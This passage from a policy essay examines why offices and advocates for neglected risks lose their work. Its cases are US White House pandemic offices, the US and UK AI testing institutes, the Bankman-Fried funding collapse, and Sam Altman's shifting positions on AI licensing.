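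Hiring more people does little to protect a group from a shared shock. With ten advocates and the same 20 per cent risk of a shock, the chance that someone remains is 79 per cent. Keeping the group at five and halving the risk of the shock gives the same result, and finding a second donor may be much cheaper than paying five more salaries. As long as the group depends on that one donor, its chance of survival can't exceed 80 per cent, however large it grows.

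The studies of departures give further reasons to doubt that people leave independently of one another. One person's exit can make others more likely to go. After a scientist died, for example, their collaborators published less in the field. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that former staff members were less likely to work as lobbyists at all once their senator had left. The German health reformers, who had started together on one commission, reached retirement at around the same time. People who start working on an issue together tend to be close in age and to share an outlook and a source of money, so the members of a founding group are likely to be less independent of one another than the group's size suggests.

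Succession can make up for having few people. If the holder of a single post has the same 10 per cent chance of leaving each year, but a capable successor takes over four times out of five, the yearly chance that the work stops is only 2 per cent. The chance that it continues for ten years is 82 per cent, which is better than for five advocates facing a shared shock. But the post can also disappear if the agency closes. At the closure rate of about 4 per cent a year in Lewis's data on federal agencies, the chance that both the agency and the work in that post last ten years is about 54 per cent. That chance would be lower still in an office that rarely finds good successors.

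These figures all give the chance that somebody is still present, but the work may not get done even then. After Liu left Nanchang, other officials remained in the planning bureau, but their ordinary duties took up their time. If a budget committee trusts only one of five advocates, the other four do not raise the 35 per cent chance of keeping that trust for ten years. If each advocate who stays has an even chance of being able to do what the issue needs, the 88 per cent for an independent group of five falls to 62 per cent, or to 49 per cent with the shared shock.

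## How an office can survive and stop doing its work

An agency can keep its name, budget and place in the government directory after it has stopped doing the work its founders intended. Lewis counts such an agency as alive in his figures, but whether its survival preserves an issue depends on what survived. American offices for pandemics and for AI testing have each kept some things and lost others.

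### Two White House pandemic offices

Presidents have opened and closed White House posts for biological threats several times, reopening them only after an emergency. Bill Clinton's National Security Council (NSC), the staff that coordinates security policy for the president, had a health adviser named Kenneth Bernard. George W. Bush's administration dropped the post in 2001, then brought Bernard back to work on biodefence after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators that autumn. Barack Obama's staff merged the biodefence office into others in 2009, then created a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

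In May 2018 John Bolton, Donald Trump's new national security adviser, reorganized the NSC. Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, who headed its global health directorate, left, and nobody took over his post. When covid-19 reached the United States two years later, former officials disagreed about what Bolton had done. Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, wrote in the Washington Post in March 2020 that the White House had closed it, which left no senior official there whose whole job was to prepare for a pandemic. Tim Morrison replied in the same newspaper a few days later that nobody had dissolved it. Bolton had merged three overlapping directorates, covering arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health, into one that Morrison then led. Morrison argued that the combined staff were stronger because they could share expertise.

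Cameron and Morrison disagreed mainly about which facts mattered. The directorate lost its name and its senior director, but many of its staff kept working on biological threats. The administration also published a national biodefence strategy in September 2018, after the merger, so somebody was still maintaining proposals. But the person who represented pandemic issues at senior meetings now had to cover nuclear weapons and chemical attacks as well, and an issue that needs attention in quiet years is likely to lose out under that arrangement.

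Events in early 2020 partly support both of them. The New York Times reported that the NSC office that tracked pandemics received intelligence in early January predicting that the virus would spread to the United States. Within weeks its staff were raising options such as keeping people home from work. They had noticed the danger, as Morrison would have expected, but could not get the president to act on it for many weeks. A separate directorate might have done no better, since its head would have faced the same president.

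Obama's staff had also left behind a 69-page playbook for the early response to an outbreak. It still existed in 2020, but nobody with authority treated it as the current plan. In March, Politico reported that the Trump administration had not followed it, and an official replied that newer plans had superseded it.

Joe Biden restored the separate directorate in 2021 and put Cameron back in charge. Congress then tried to make the work harder to undo by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy inside the White House, in a law Biden signed in December 2022. The law gave the office a director, a list of duties and an obligation to report. Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force general, became its first director in 2023.

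Friedrichs left when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Gerald Parker, a veterinarian and former federal health official, took charge of biosecurity at the White House but worked from the NSC. He resigned that July. News reports in 2025 described the statutory pandemic office as almost or entirely without staff. Congress had not repealed the law requiring the office, but the president chooses its director, so a president who doesn't want the office can leave the post empty.

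The directorate left by the 2018 merger would have been more useful in preparing for the next pandemic than the office that the 2022 law preserved in name. The merger removed a title but kept many of the staff, while the office had hardly any.

### The AI testing centre under its first two names

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has changed its name twice since the Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that works on measurement and technical standards. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* dates the appointment of the centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, to February 2024 and the centre's first $10 million to March. Kelly had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House.

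The centre had no power to make companies submit their models, so it relied on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024. According to NIST's news items, the centre's early public work included draft guidelines and a test, run jointly with its British equivalent, of a model that the developer had not yet released.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and Kelly left in early February 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the announcement, in which the department complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The department told the centre to evaluate American systems and make sure they were secure, to examine foreign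 ones, and to represent the United States in international discussions.

The renaming changed how the centre defined the problem more than it changed its daily work. In a March presentation to an advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. Two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, and the others were about competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. An official who worried about companies losing control of their own systems would have had to fit that concern under "secure deployment". But the centre kept testing models after Kelly's departure and the change of government. It evaluated several from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and published the results.

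### Burns, Fall and an acting director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the centre. Burns had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, including well-known work on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been in a bitter dispute with the administration for months. According to MeriTalk's summary of the same report, the White House acted after realizing he had worked there.

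The Commerce Department described these events differently. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected someone else, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. Both accounts can be true, because a director in his first week is usually still onboarding. But only the Post's account gives a reason why the department changed its mind about a man it had just hired.

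If past work at Anthropic rules a candidate out, the centre will have trouble recruiting. Few people have tested the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for one of a handful of companies. A government that falls out with one company then loses access to that company's former staff as well.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over the same month. He resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Commerce official said the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, also became the centre's acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent head "in the coming weeks". Nearly sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent head.

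An acting head with a whole agency to run cannot give one small unit much time. Raman can keep the centre's current work going, but a permanent director would have more reason to fight for its budget and its right to publish.

### Why the centre stopped publishing

Leaderless offices often go quiet, but Fall was in post when the centre was told to stop publishing in June 2026. Trump had signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. The following week, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop issuing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

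The June order gave much of the centre's subject area to other agencies. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency would develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They would also decide how capable a model had to be before the process covered it. The NSA director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

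Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to count for more in model testing. Their argument was serious because models that can break into computer systems had appeared that spring, and a detailed public account of what such a model can do might help an attacker. Other officials resented the change because they thought the order had set up a new group to do the centre's existing job. OpenAI sided with the centre and asked the administration to give the centre more resources.

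The centre kept testing models after it was ordered to stop publishing. In June its staff were still evaluating them internally and working with other agencies. The centre also had agreements with more companies than before. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed tests both before and after release. White House officials had the centre take down its announcement of that work, but this did not by itself cancel the agreements.

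Publication did not stop altogether either, although Associated Press' summary suggests that it did. In August the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) released a letter from Ro Khanna, their senior member, complaining that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The centre was evidently still publishing some evaluations, then. Khanna (2026) also pointed out that the administration had told the centre, in its own AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. NIST has also announced a guidance paper from the centre on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. The announcement uses the centre's third name, so the paper probably came out in the autumn. The main loss was the centre's public assessments of how capable and how safe particular models are.

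Those assessments were the centre's most useful contribution to keeping the issue alive. A legislator who wants to know whether the danger is growing can compare one public report with the next. A classified benchmark may reduce the risk as well or better if the right officials read it and act, but the public cannot tell whether they do, and an advocate cannot quote it at a budget hearing. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* calls the halt censorship of a civilian body whose job is to work in public. Budd, a Republican, objected on more practical grounds, writing that open findings help outside researchers and warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

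The administration had tied the halt to carrying out the June order, so it may have meant the halt to be temporary. A large part of that work was a voluntary framework for testing models, which officials finished in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them. By November the centre had still not resumed its model assessments, so the halt looks more like a policy than a temporary pause.

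### Independence or prominence

The testing centre changed its name a second time because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered the whole executive branch to adopt it. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, describes how NASA hurried to change its documents and digital systems. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has kept its mission on paper, since NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes it as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, now on "commercial SI systems".

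The centre's place in the government was changing more. On 12 October CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described a looser arrangement in which staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

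A senior Commerce official told The Information that about six months earlier Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre with him. If that is right, the White House became involved in about April, when Burns lost his job. That was before Fall left, so the lack of a permanent director did not cause the White House's involvement, although it may have made the later steps easier.

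Critics of the move fear for the centre's independence. They told Associated Press that officials close to the president could alter or mute its findings on subjects such as bioweapons to suit an industry that the administration has largely trusted to regulate itself. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, added that treating model safety as a security matter favours secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

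Others see a chance of more prominence and perhaps more money. A president can easily overlook a unit with $10 million a year, several levels down in the Commerce Department, but officials who work beside the president's advisers are harder to ignore. Kratsios is also a plausible ally. He told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

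The pandemic directorate had this kind of prominence. Its staff worked in the White House and could raise an alarm within weeks, which a unit at NIST might not have managed. But they depended completely on what the president and his national security adviser wanted. Closeness to the president also makes an unwelcome warning easier to suppress, and the public would be less likely to find out.

The evidence so far favours the critics. One of the two White House officials Lutnick invited in was among those who ordered the halt in publishing. The promised benefits had not appeared by November, when the centre's budget was still $10 million. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, the other members come from the Federal Trade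 Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew whether his role would include setting safety standards or reviewing advanced models.

### The centre's money and the bill to protect it

The centre received $10 million in 2024, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million again for the 2026 fiscal year. In the meantime, it had begun testing models from more companies, and those models could do a wider range of things.

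On 25 June 2026, about two weeks after the halt, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

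The committee vote is the last step reported for the bill, which still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Even if the bill passes, its authorization only sets a maximum for funding, and Congress has to approve the money separately each year.

The law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, since the statutory agencies in Lewis's data closed less often than others. But nobody in the administration has proposed abolishing it. The danger is that the centre will stop doing its work while remaining in law, as the pandemic office did. To protect that work, a law would have to cover what officials have taken away. It could set a date for publishing each assessment, with a classified annex for dangerous details, and a deadline for naming a director. Congress could then at least see when officials missed either deadline.

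### The British institute after Rishi Sunak

Britain's equivalent began as a project closely associated with one politician, the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. In 2023 he set up a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million and made the technology investor Ian Hogarth its chair. That November he hosted the world's first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Eight months later he lost a general election to the Labour Party.

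Labour kept the institute, which should have shrunk or closed if the issue had depended on Sunak. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American government made a similar change four months later, also dropping the word "safety" and putting more weight on security.

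The British staff continued to publish, however. They had released Inspect, a free software tool for testing models, while Sunak was in office. Under Labour they ran joint tests with the American centre, started a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and in December 2025 published a long report on trends across two years of their own testing. Hogarth stayed on as chair after the election. Oliver Ilott, the civil servant who first ran the institute, later handed over to an interim director, Adam Beaumont from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute continued its work under an interim head, just as the American centre had continued to publish after Kelly left.

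Money is the most obvious difference between the two. Associated Press reports that the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would put the institute's budget at around $80 million a year. The institute can hire researchers who would otherwise work for AI companies and test several kinds of danger at once.

Sunak's defeat was a fairly easy test for the institute. Labour had promised in its manifesto to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, so the new ministers wanted an institute that understood those models. Most British civil servants also keep their posts when the government changes. The case shows that an office can outlast its founder when the next government agrees with its purpose, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen under a prime minister who thought AI safety was a mistake.

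The summits that Sunak started kept less of their focus on safety than the institute did. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, but the later hosts broadened the agenda to investment, access and economic benefits, and safety became a smaller part of it. Sunak's exit probably did not cause this, because governments had already agreed at Bletchley that France would host a later summit, and each host sets its own programme. The summits passed to a new host each time, whereas the institute had permanent staff working on one subject.

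Sunak remained a member of Parliament and in October 2025 took paid advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic. By then the institute he had founded no longer depended on his support.

### Which protections mattered

The four offices kept very different things.

| | Name | Leadership | Staff and expertise | Output | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NSC pandemic directorate after 2018** | Lost in a merger | Lost its own senior director | Many stayed | A strategy, and early warnings in 2020 | Kept its place in the White House |
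| **Statutory pandemic office since 2025** | Kept | Director left with Biden | Few or none in 2025 | Little visible | A place in the White House, but hardly anyone to use it |
| **US AI testing centre, late 2026** | Changed twice | Acting director | Some departures, and testing went on after the halt | Model assessments halted, some guidance continued | Voluntary agreements with five large developers |
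| **UK AI Security Institute** | One word changed | Handed over, with the same chair | Much larger team | Continued | Voluntary agreements with developers |

An office's name mattered least to whether its work continued. The British institute continued its work under a new name, while the statutory pandemic office lost its staff without being renamed. A new name can still signal a new definition of the problem, as it did in both AI cases.

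Whether an office worked did not depend on whether it had a statute. The pandemic office is the only one of the four that Congress created by law, and it lost the most. The British institute has never had a statute of its own. Statutes are still useful, because a future president could restaff the pandemic office without asking Congress for anything. But whoever is in charge decides whether the work gets done.

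Funding is a better explanation of how much work an office can do than of whether it is allowed to do it. The American centre published its assessment of DeepSeek on a small budget, then stopped publishing model assessments while its budget stayed similar. With $100 million it could have tested more models, but officials could have withheld those results from the public just as easily.

The effect of leadership is harder to judge. The centre published after Kelly left and stopped while Fall was there, so it could publish without a director, and having one didn't ensure that it would continue. Still, Burns lasted four days and Fall three months, and neither had time to build the alliances that help an official resist an order. A director with several years in the post and friends in Congress might have won at least a partial exemption in June. Nobody can test this, but it is the best argument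 that the turnover did lasting damage.

Political support mattered most, and an executive office depends first on the people directly above it. A unanimous committee, a Republican senator, a senior Democrat and one of the companies the centre tests all wanted it to do more, but none of them could give it orders, as Cairncross could. The British institute, by contrast, had the backing of the ministers who controlled it, both before and after the election. Support from elsewhere can help keep an office open, and may bring it money, but it works slowly.

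That conclusion is a problem for those who trust organizations, because it means an office's work depends on a few individuals whom the office did not choose. But the conclusion is based on only four offices, all under the direct control of a president or ministers. An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms, or a private institute with its own endowment, might be better able to keep doing its work.

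An office that survives has some value even when its work stops. If the White House lifted the halt tomorrow, the AI testing centre could probably publish quickly, because it has evaluators, methods and agreements with developers. The pandemic office, as news reports described it in 2025, would first have to recruit staff, and a policy window might close before the new staff learned the job. The centre loses some of this advantage with every evaluator who leaves, and Associated Press reports that some have already gone.

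## When an advocate's reputation damages the issue

According to the Washington Post's sources, Collin Burns lost his post at the AI testing centre because of where he had worked. Nobody had accused him of wrongdoing. An advocate's connections or conduct can likewise count against an issue, even though the danger hasn't changed.

This happens partly because audiences judge a claim by its source. A legislator who hears that the country should spend $30 billion preparing for pandemics usually can't check the figure, so she considers who is asking. If the advocate turns out to be a fraud, she has good reason to doubt whatever she accepted on his word, but not what she could have checked elsewhere. The damage should therefore be smaller for a risk with a public record of measurements, like the seepage readings in the invented dam example, than for one that officials know only through a trusted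 expert.

Opponents can use an advocate's bad reputation to discredit even people who never relied on him. Allies then withdraw to protect themselves. A university may still think the advocate was right about the danger, but it gains nothing from being associated with him. Each withdrawal is sensible on its own, but together they leave fewer people willing to speak for the issue.

The damage depends on what people have learned about the advocate. A scandal makes them doubt the advocate's honesty or judgement, even if it has nothing to do with the issue, as with the offensive old email for which the philosopher Nick Bostrom apologized in 2023. Partisan labelling can do damage without any misconduct, by persuading one party that the issue belongs to the other. If an advocate changes sides, opponents can point out that someone who once argued for the proposal now argues against it.

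### What the Bankman-Fried brothers wanted

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had an estimated fortune of $22 billion at 29. He and his younger brother Gabe followed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Gabe founded the advocacy group Guarding Against Pandemics in July 2020, and Sam funded it.

They mainly asked Congress for the $30 billion that the Biden administration had first proposed for vaccine development, medical stockpiles and similar programmes. Gabe told Harris, a journalist at The American Prospect, that he wanted the United States to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak. Sam wanted to keep the subject out of party politics. He thought few people had yet made it part of their political identity, so Congress might pass the funding as a routine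 budget item before the next outbreak forced anyone to choose between health and freedom. Harris pointed out that this plan had a weakness, because when Congress has to shrink a bill, it first cuts the items that no group of voters will defend.

Diamond reports in *Before FTX collapse, founder poured millions into pandemic prevention* that the brothers and their network spent at least $70 million on the cause from October 2021. The table shows their main political efforts. The Oregon money was probably part of the $28 million.

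| Effort | Spending | Position before FTX collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying Congress and the White House | Over $1 million in a year, with at least 26 lobbyists | Congress had not passed the plan |
| Protect Our Future, a political action committee | About $28 million | Had supported Democratic candidates across the country |
| Carrick Flynn's primary campaign in Oregon | Over $11 million | Flynn lost in May 2022 with less than 19 per cent |
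| A California ballot measure | $12 million | Postponed from 2022 to 2024 |

Most of this had gone badly while Bankman-Fried was still welcome in Washington, so the later scandal cannot explain those failures. Puck reported in 2022 that the push for $30 billion had "basically failed", because the main spending bill never included anything close to that sum and Senator Joe Manchin then blocked the bill. In California, the measure's backers deliberately missed a June 2022 deadline because inflation had made any tax increase unpopular, according to KFF Health News' *California's Public Health Tax Is Dead for the Year*. *The Last Trace of Sam Bankman-Fried's Political Ambitions* (2024) adds that Governor Gavin Newsom, who was up for reelection, had sent word that he didn't want a tax increase on the same ballot.

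Some of Bankman-Fried's money did go to Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Robert Garcia, two California candidates who said they would make pandemic preparedness a priority. Both won seats in Congress in November 2022, the month his company collapsed.

### What stopped in November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had siphoned at least $10 billion from customers and investors, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He is serving a 25-year sentence.

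Gabe resigned from Guarding Against Pandemics within days. An interim director said he hoped to keep up the momentum, but the group ended its lobbying contracts, and by June 2024 its federal campaign committee had raised nothing since the month before the collapse. A communications firm that had been building the group's profile in Washington stopped work almost at once. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, had received a third of a $5 million grant for pandemic reporting when it learned that the rest was on hold.

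These losses would probably have followed even if Bankman-Fried had lost his fortune honestly, because the lobbyists would still have gone unpaid. Other reactions make sense only as attempts to avoid embarrassment. Stanford University had announced $1.5 million from the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, for research on preventing pandemics. Devex reports that Stanford took the announcement down, although doing so saved it no money. Nearly 200 elected officials had taken his campaign contributions, and many of them, mostly Democrats, had to return the money, according to Fortune (2023). Officials who had just done so had a reason to avoid his favourite subject for a while.

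The California ballot measure makes it easier to separate the effects of lost money from those of lost reputation, because it had a second large donor and continued after the collapse. It would have taxed income above $5 million an extra 0.75 per cent for ten years. Officials expected this to raise between $500 million and $1.5 billion a year, half of it for a new institute to detect and prevent pandemics. The measure's other large donor, Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given about $10 million but declined to fund the 2024 campaign.

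By late 2023 the campaign had $78.56, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What’s the fate of California’s pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023). When the newspaper asked how an opponent might attack the measure, Matt Lesenyie, a political scientist who had studied ballot measures, suggested asking, "Why does Sam Bankman-Fried get to write the law?" The California Medical Association still formally supported the measure, but its chief executive said he hadn't heard from the campaign in months. Politicians who had backed the measure stopped mentioning it.

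The Bankman-Fried scandal probably made fundraising harder, but the measure would have struggled without it. State filings showed no cash contributions for the 15 months before November 2023, so donations had stopped by about August 2022, some three months before the fraud became known. The campaign had just postponed its vote by two years, which left donors with little reason to hurry. By the time it needed money again, people were tired of hearing about covid and California had a large deficit.

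Max Henderson, a former Google executive and one of the measure's two official proponents, kept going. State law let only the proponents withdraw it, and Newsom was wary of new taxes, so Henderson could bargain even with no money left. In June 2024 he withdrew the measure in return for a bill that widened a state medical research programme to cover pandemic-prevention technologies. The bill provided no extra funding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deals would pull pandemic preparedness, children’s health measures from November ballot* (2024). That was a poor return on more than $21 million in donations, but Henderson obtained it after the donors, consultants and lobbyists had gone, which is a point in favour of persistent individuals.

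Congress did not abandon pandemic preparedness either. It passed the law creating the White House pandemic office in December 2022, the month of Bankman-Fried's arrest. The law's supporters had begun working on it before the collapse, so its passage is weak evidence about what they would have started afterwards. Still, legislators were willing to vote for pandemic preparedness when people other than Bankman-Fried asked for it.

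### The Future Fund and AI safety

Bankman-Fried also paid for work on AI safety, mostly through the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. By the middle of the year, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth about $20 million. The New York Times later found that FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, but that figure includes investments in companies.

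The fund's staff resigned in the week of the bankruptcy and said that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Some university researchers never received their money, while others tried to return theirs before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, had received $6.5 million, and Nover reported during Bankman-Fried's 2023 trial that FTX's new managers were looking at whether they could recover it. A grantee might therefore have to repay money it had already spent, which is worse than losing a donor. Open Philanthropy said within days that it might help affected charities, which made the situation less severe for some of them.

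Fortune (2022) treated the bad publicity as a separate harm from the lost money, because Bankman-Fried had been the best-known supporter of a movement with many ties to AI safety research. Yet the following year was AI safety's best in politics up to that point. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed. Six months later senators were asking its chief executive how to regulate AI, and six months after that Sunak held his summit at Bletchley Park. Pandemic prevention and AI safety had lost the same donor to the same scandal, but a policy window was closing for pandemic prevention and opening for AI safety, and that seems to have mattered far more than Bankman-Fried's disgrace.

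### Whether the public noticed

Surveys test reputation more directly. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a compilation from June 2023, relies heavily on work by Rethink Priorities, a research organization with close ties to effective altruism. In one of its surveys, 233 people had heard of effective altruism, and 13 of them (about 6 per cent) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had first heard of it. The compilation gives this as 1.1 per cent of all respondents, which understates the share because it counts people who had never heard of the movement and could hardly mention its scandal.

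Rethink Priorities also surveyed the American public before and after FTX's collapse, then surveyed more educated and better-informed groups in February and March 2023. Few people in any group knew of effective altruism. Those who did still viewed it favourably on average, perhaps slightly more so than before. But people who knew about both the movement and FTX were more negative, by an estimated 1.5 standard deviations, which would be an enormous difference, though the estimate was very uncertain. It also compares different people at one time rather than the same people before and after, and those who follow financial scandals may have liked the movement less to begin with.

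Effective altruists themselves reacted more strongly. In December 2022, Sleegers and Moss asked them about their satisfaction with the movement and their trust in its leaders and organizations (*FTX Community Response Survey Results*, 2023). When Rethink Priorities repeated some of the questions later, trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further. Forty-six per cent wanted the community to change more than it had in response to FTX, and 26 per cent disagreed. Forty-one per cent agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum, and 22 per cent disagreed.

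So the general public mostly didn't notice, while the people who do the work lost some confidence in their leaders. Neither result measures opinion among the officials, donors and journalists on whom a neglected issue depends. There are only a few thousand of them, almost all had heard of FTX, and a national survey would include hardly any.

### How a scandal turns into a party label

Bankman-Fried had hoped to keep pandemic prevention out of the culture war, but he made that harder by becoming one of the largest donors to the Democrats. After FTX collapsed, Fox News criticized the Washington Post for dwelling on his pandemic work when customers had lost their savings. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, went further and suggested that public health experts had sought his money so they could lock more people down. Both could make these criticisms without showing that stockpiles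 or faster vaccines were a bad idea.

An issue can also keep a party label after the advocate who gave it that label changes sides. By February 2026, Bankman-Fried was praising Donald Trump from prison and complaining that a "Clinton-appointed" judge had sentenced him, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried is waging a social media campaign for a pardon* (Schwartz, 2026). The White House said he would not get a pardon. His change of side did not improve the standing of pandemic prevention among Republicans, who had no reason to want him as an ally.

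### Sam Altman on licensing

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention "will be critical" to reducing the risks of powerful AI (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*). Asked for specific rules, he first proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He also called for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and for audits by independent experts.

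Two years later, on 8 May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" because the United States would lose its lead, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. He was milder about voluntary standards from NIST, the testing centre's parent agency. "I don't think we need it," he said, then added that it could be helpful, as TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Pushes for More AI ‘Freedom,’ Less Regulation* reported.

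Tech Brew (2025) noted that a different party was in power by then. Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whose main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had testified beside Altman in 2023, treats the change as further evidence that nobody should trust Altman and asks why the American government still does.

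Altman's reversal hurt the licensing proposal more than it hurt his access. Senators invited him back, and he was the most prominent witness in 2025. Supporters of licensing had been able to say that even the head of the leading AI company wanted it, but now opponents could quote him too. They could also say that he had only ever wanted licences to keep out smaller competitors, which casts suspicion on people who supported licensing for other reasons. It is hard to say how many votes this changed, because Republicans had taken the White House and the Senate between the two hearings, and most of them would have opposed a licensing agency whatever Altman said.

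Altman changed his position again in September 2026. After Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to the news agency ANI. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. This was closer to his position in 2023 than in 2025, but his promise did not give a government agency the power to refuse a release.

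Altman may have been responding to the evidence, because models that could break into computer systems had appeared that year. An advocate who never changed his mind as the technology changed would be less useful. But each of his positions also suited the politics of the time, so legislators can't tell from his words alone whether he will still hold the latest one next year. Evaluators' access to OpenAI's models would be better evidence, as long as he doesn't revoke it.

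### Whether organizations are safer

An organization should withstand a scandal better than a person if it can dismiss whoever caused it and is otherwise independent of them. Guarding Against Pandemics had its own name, staff and mission, and it replaced its director within days. This made little difference because the disgraced donor was the former director's brother and had paid for nearly everything. Altman's reversals were also OpenAI's, so the company's support protected licensing no more than one man's would have. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was in a better position. The Future Fund had promised $175,000 to support a recent law graduate working there, but the centre had other funding and its own reputation in public health.

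Many organizations working on AI risk share a few donors, so criticism of one can spread to the rest. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now. Their suspicion was easier to believe because Open Philanthropy, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes, had been an early backer of OpenAI.

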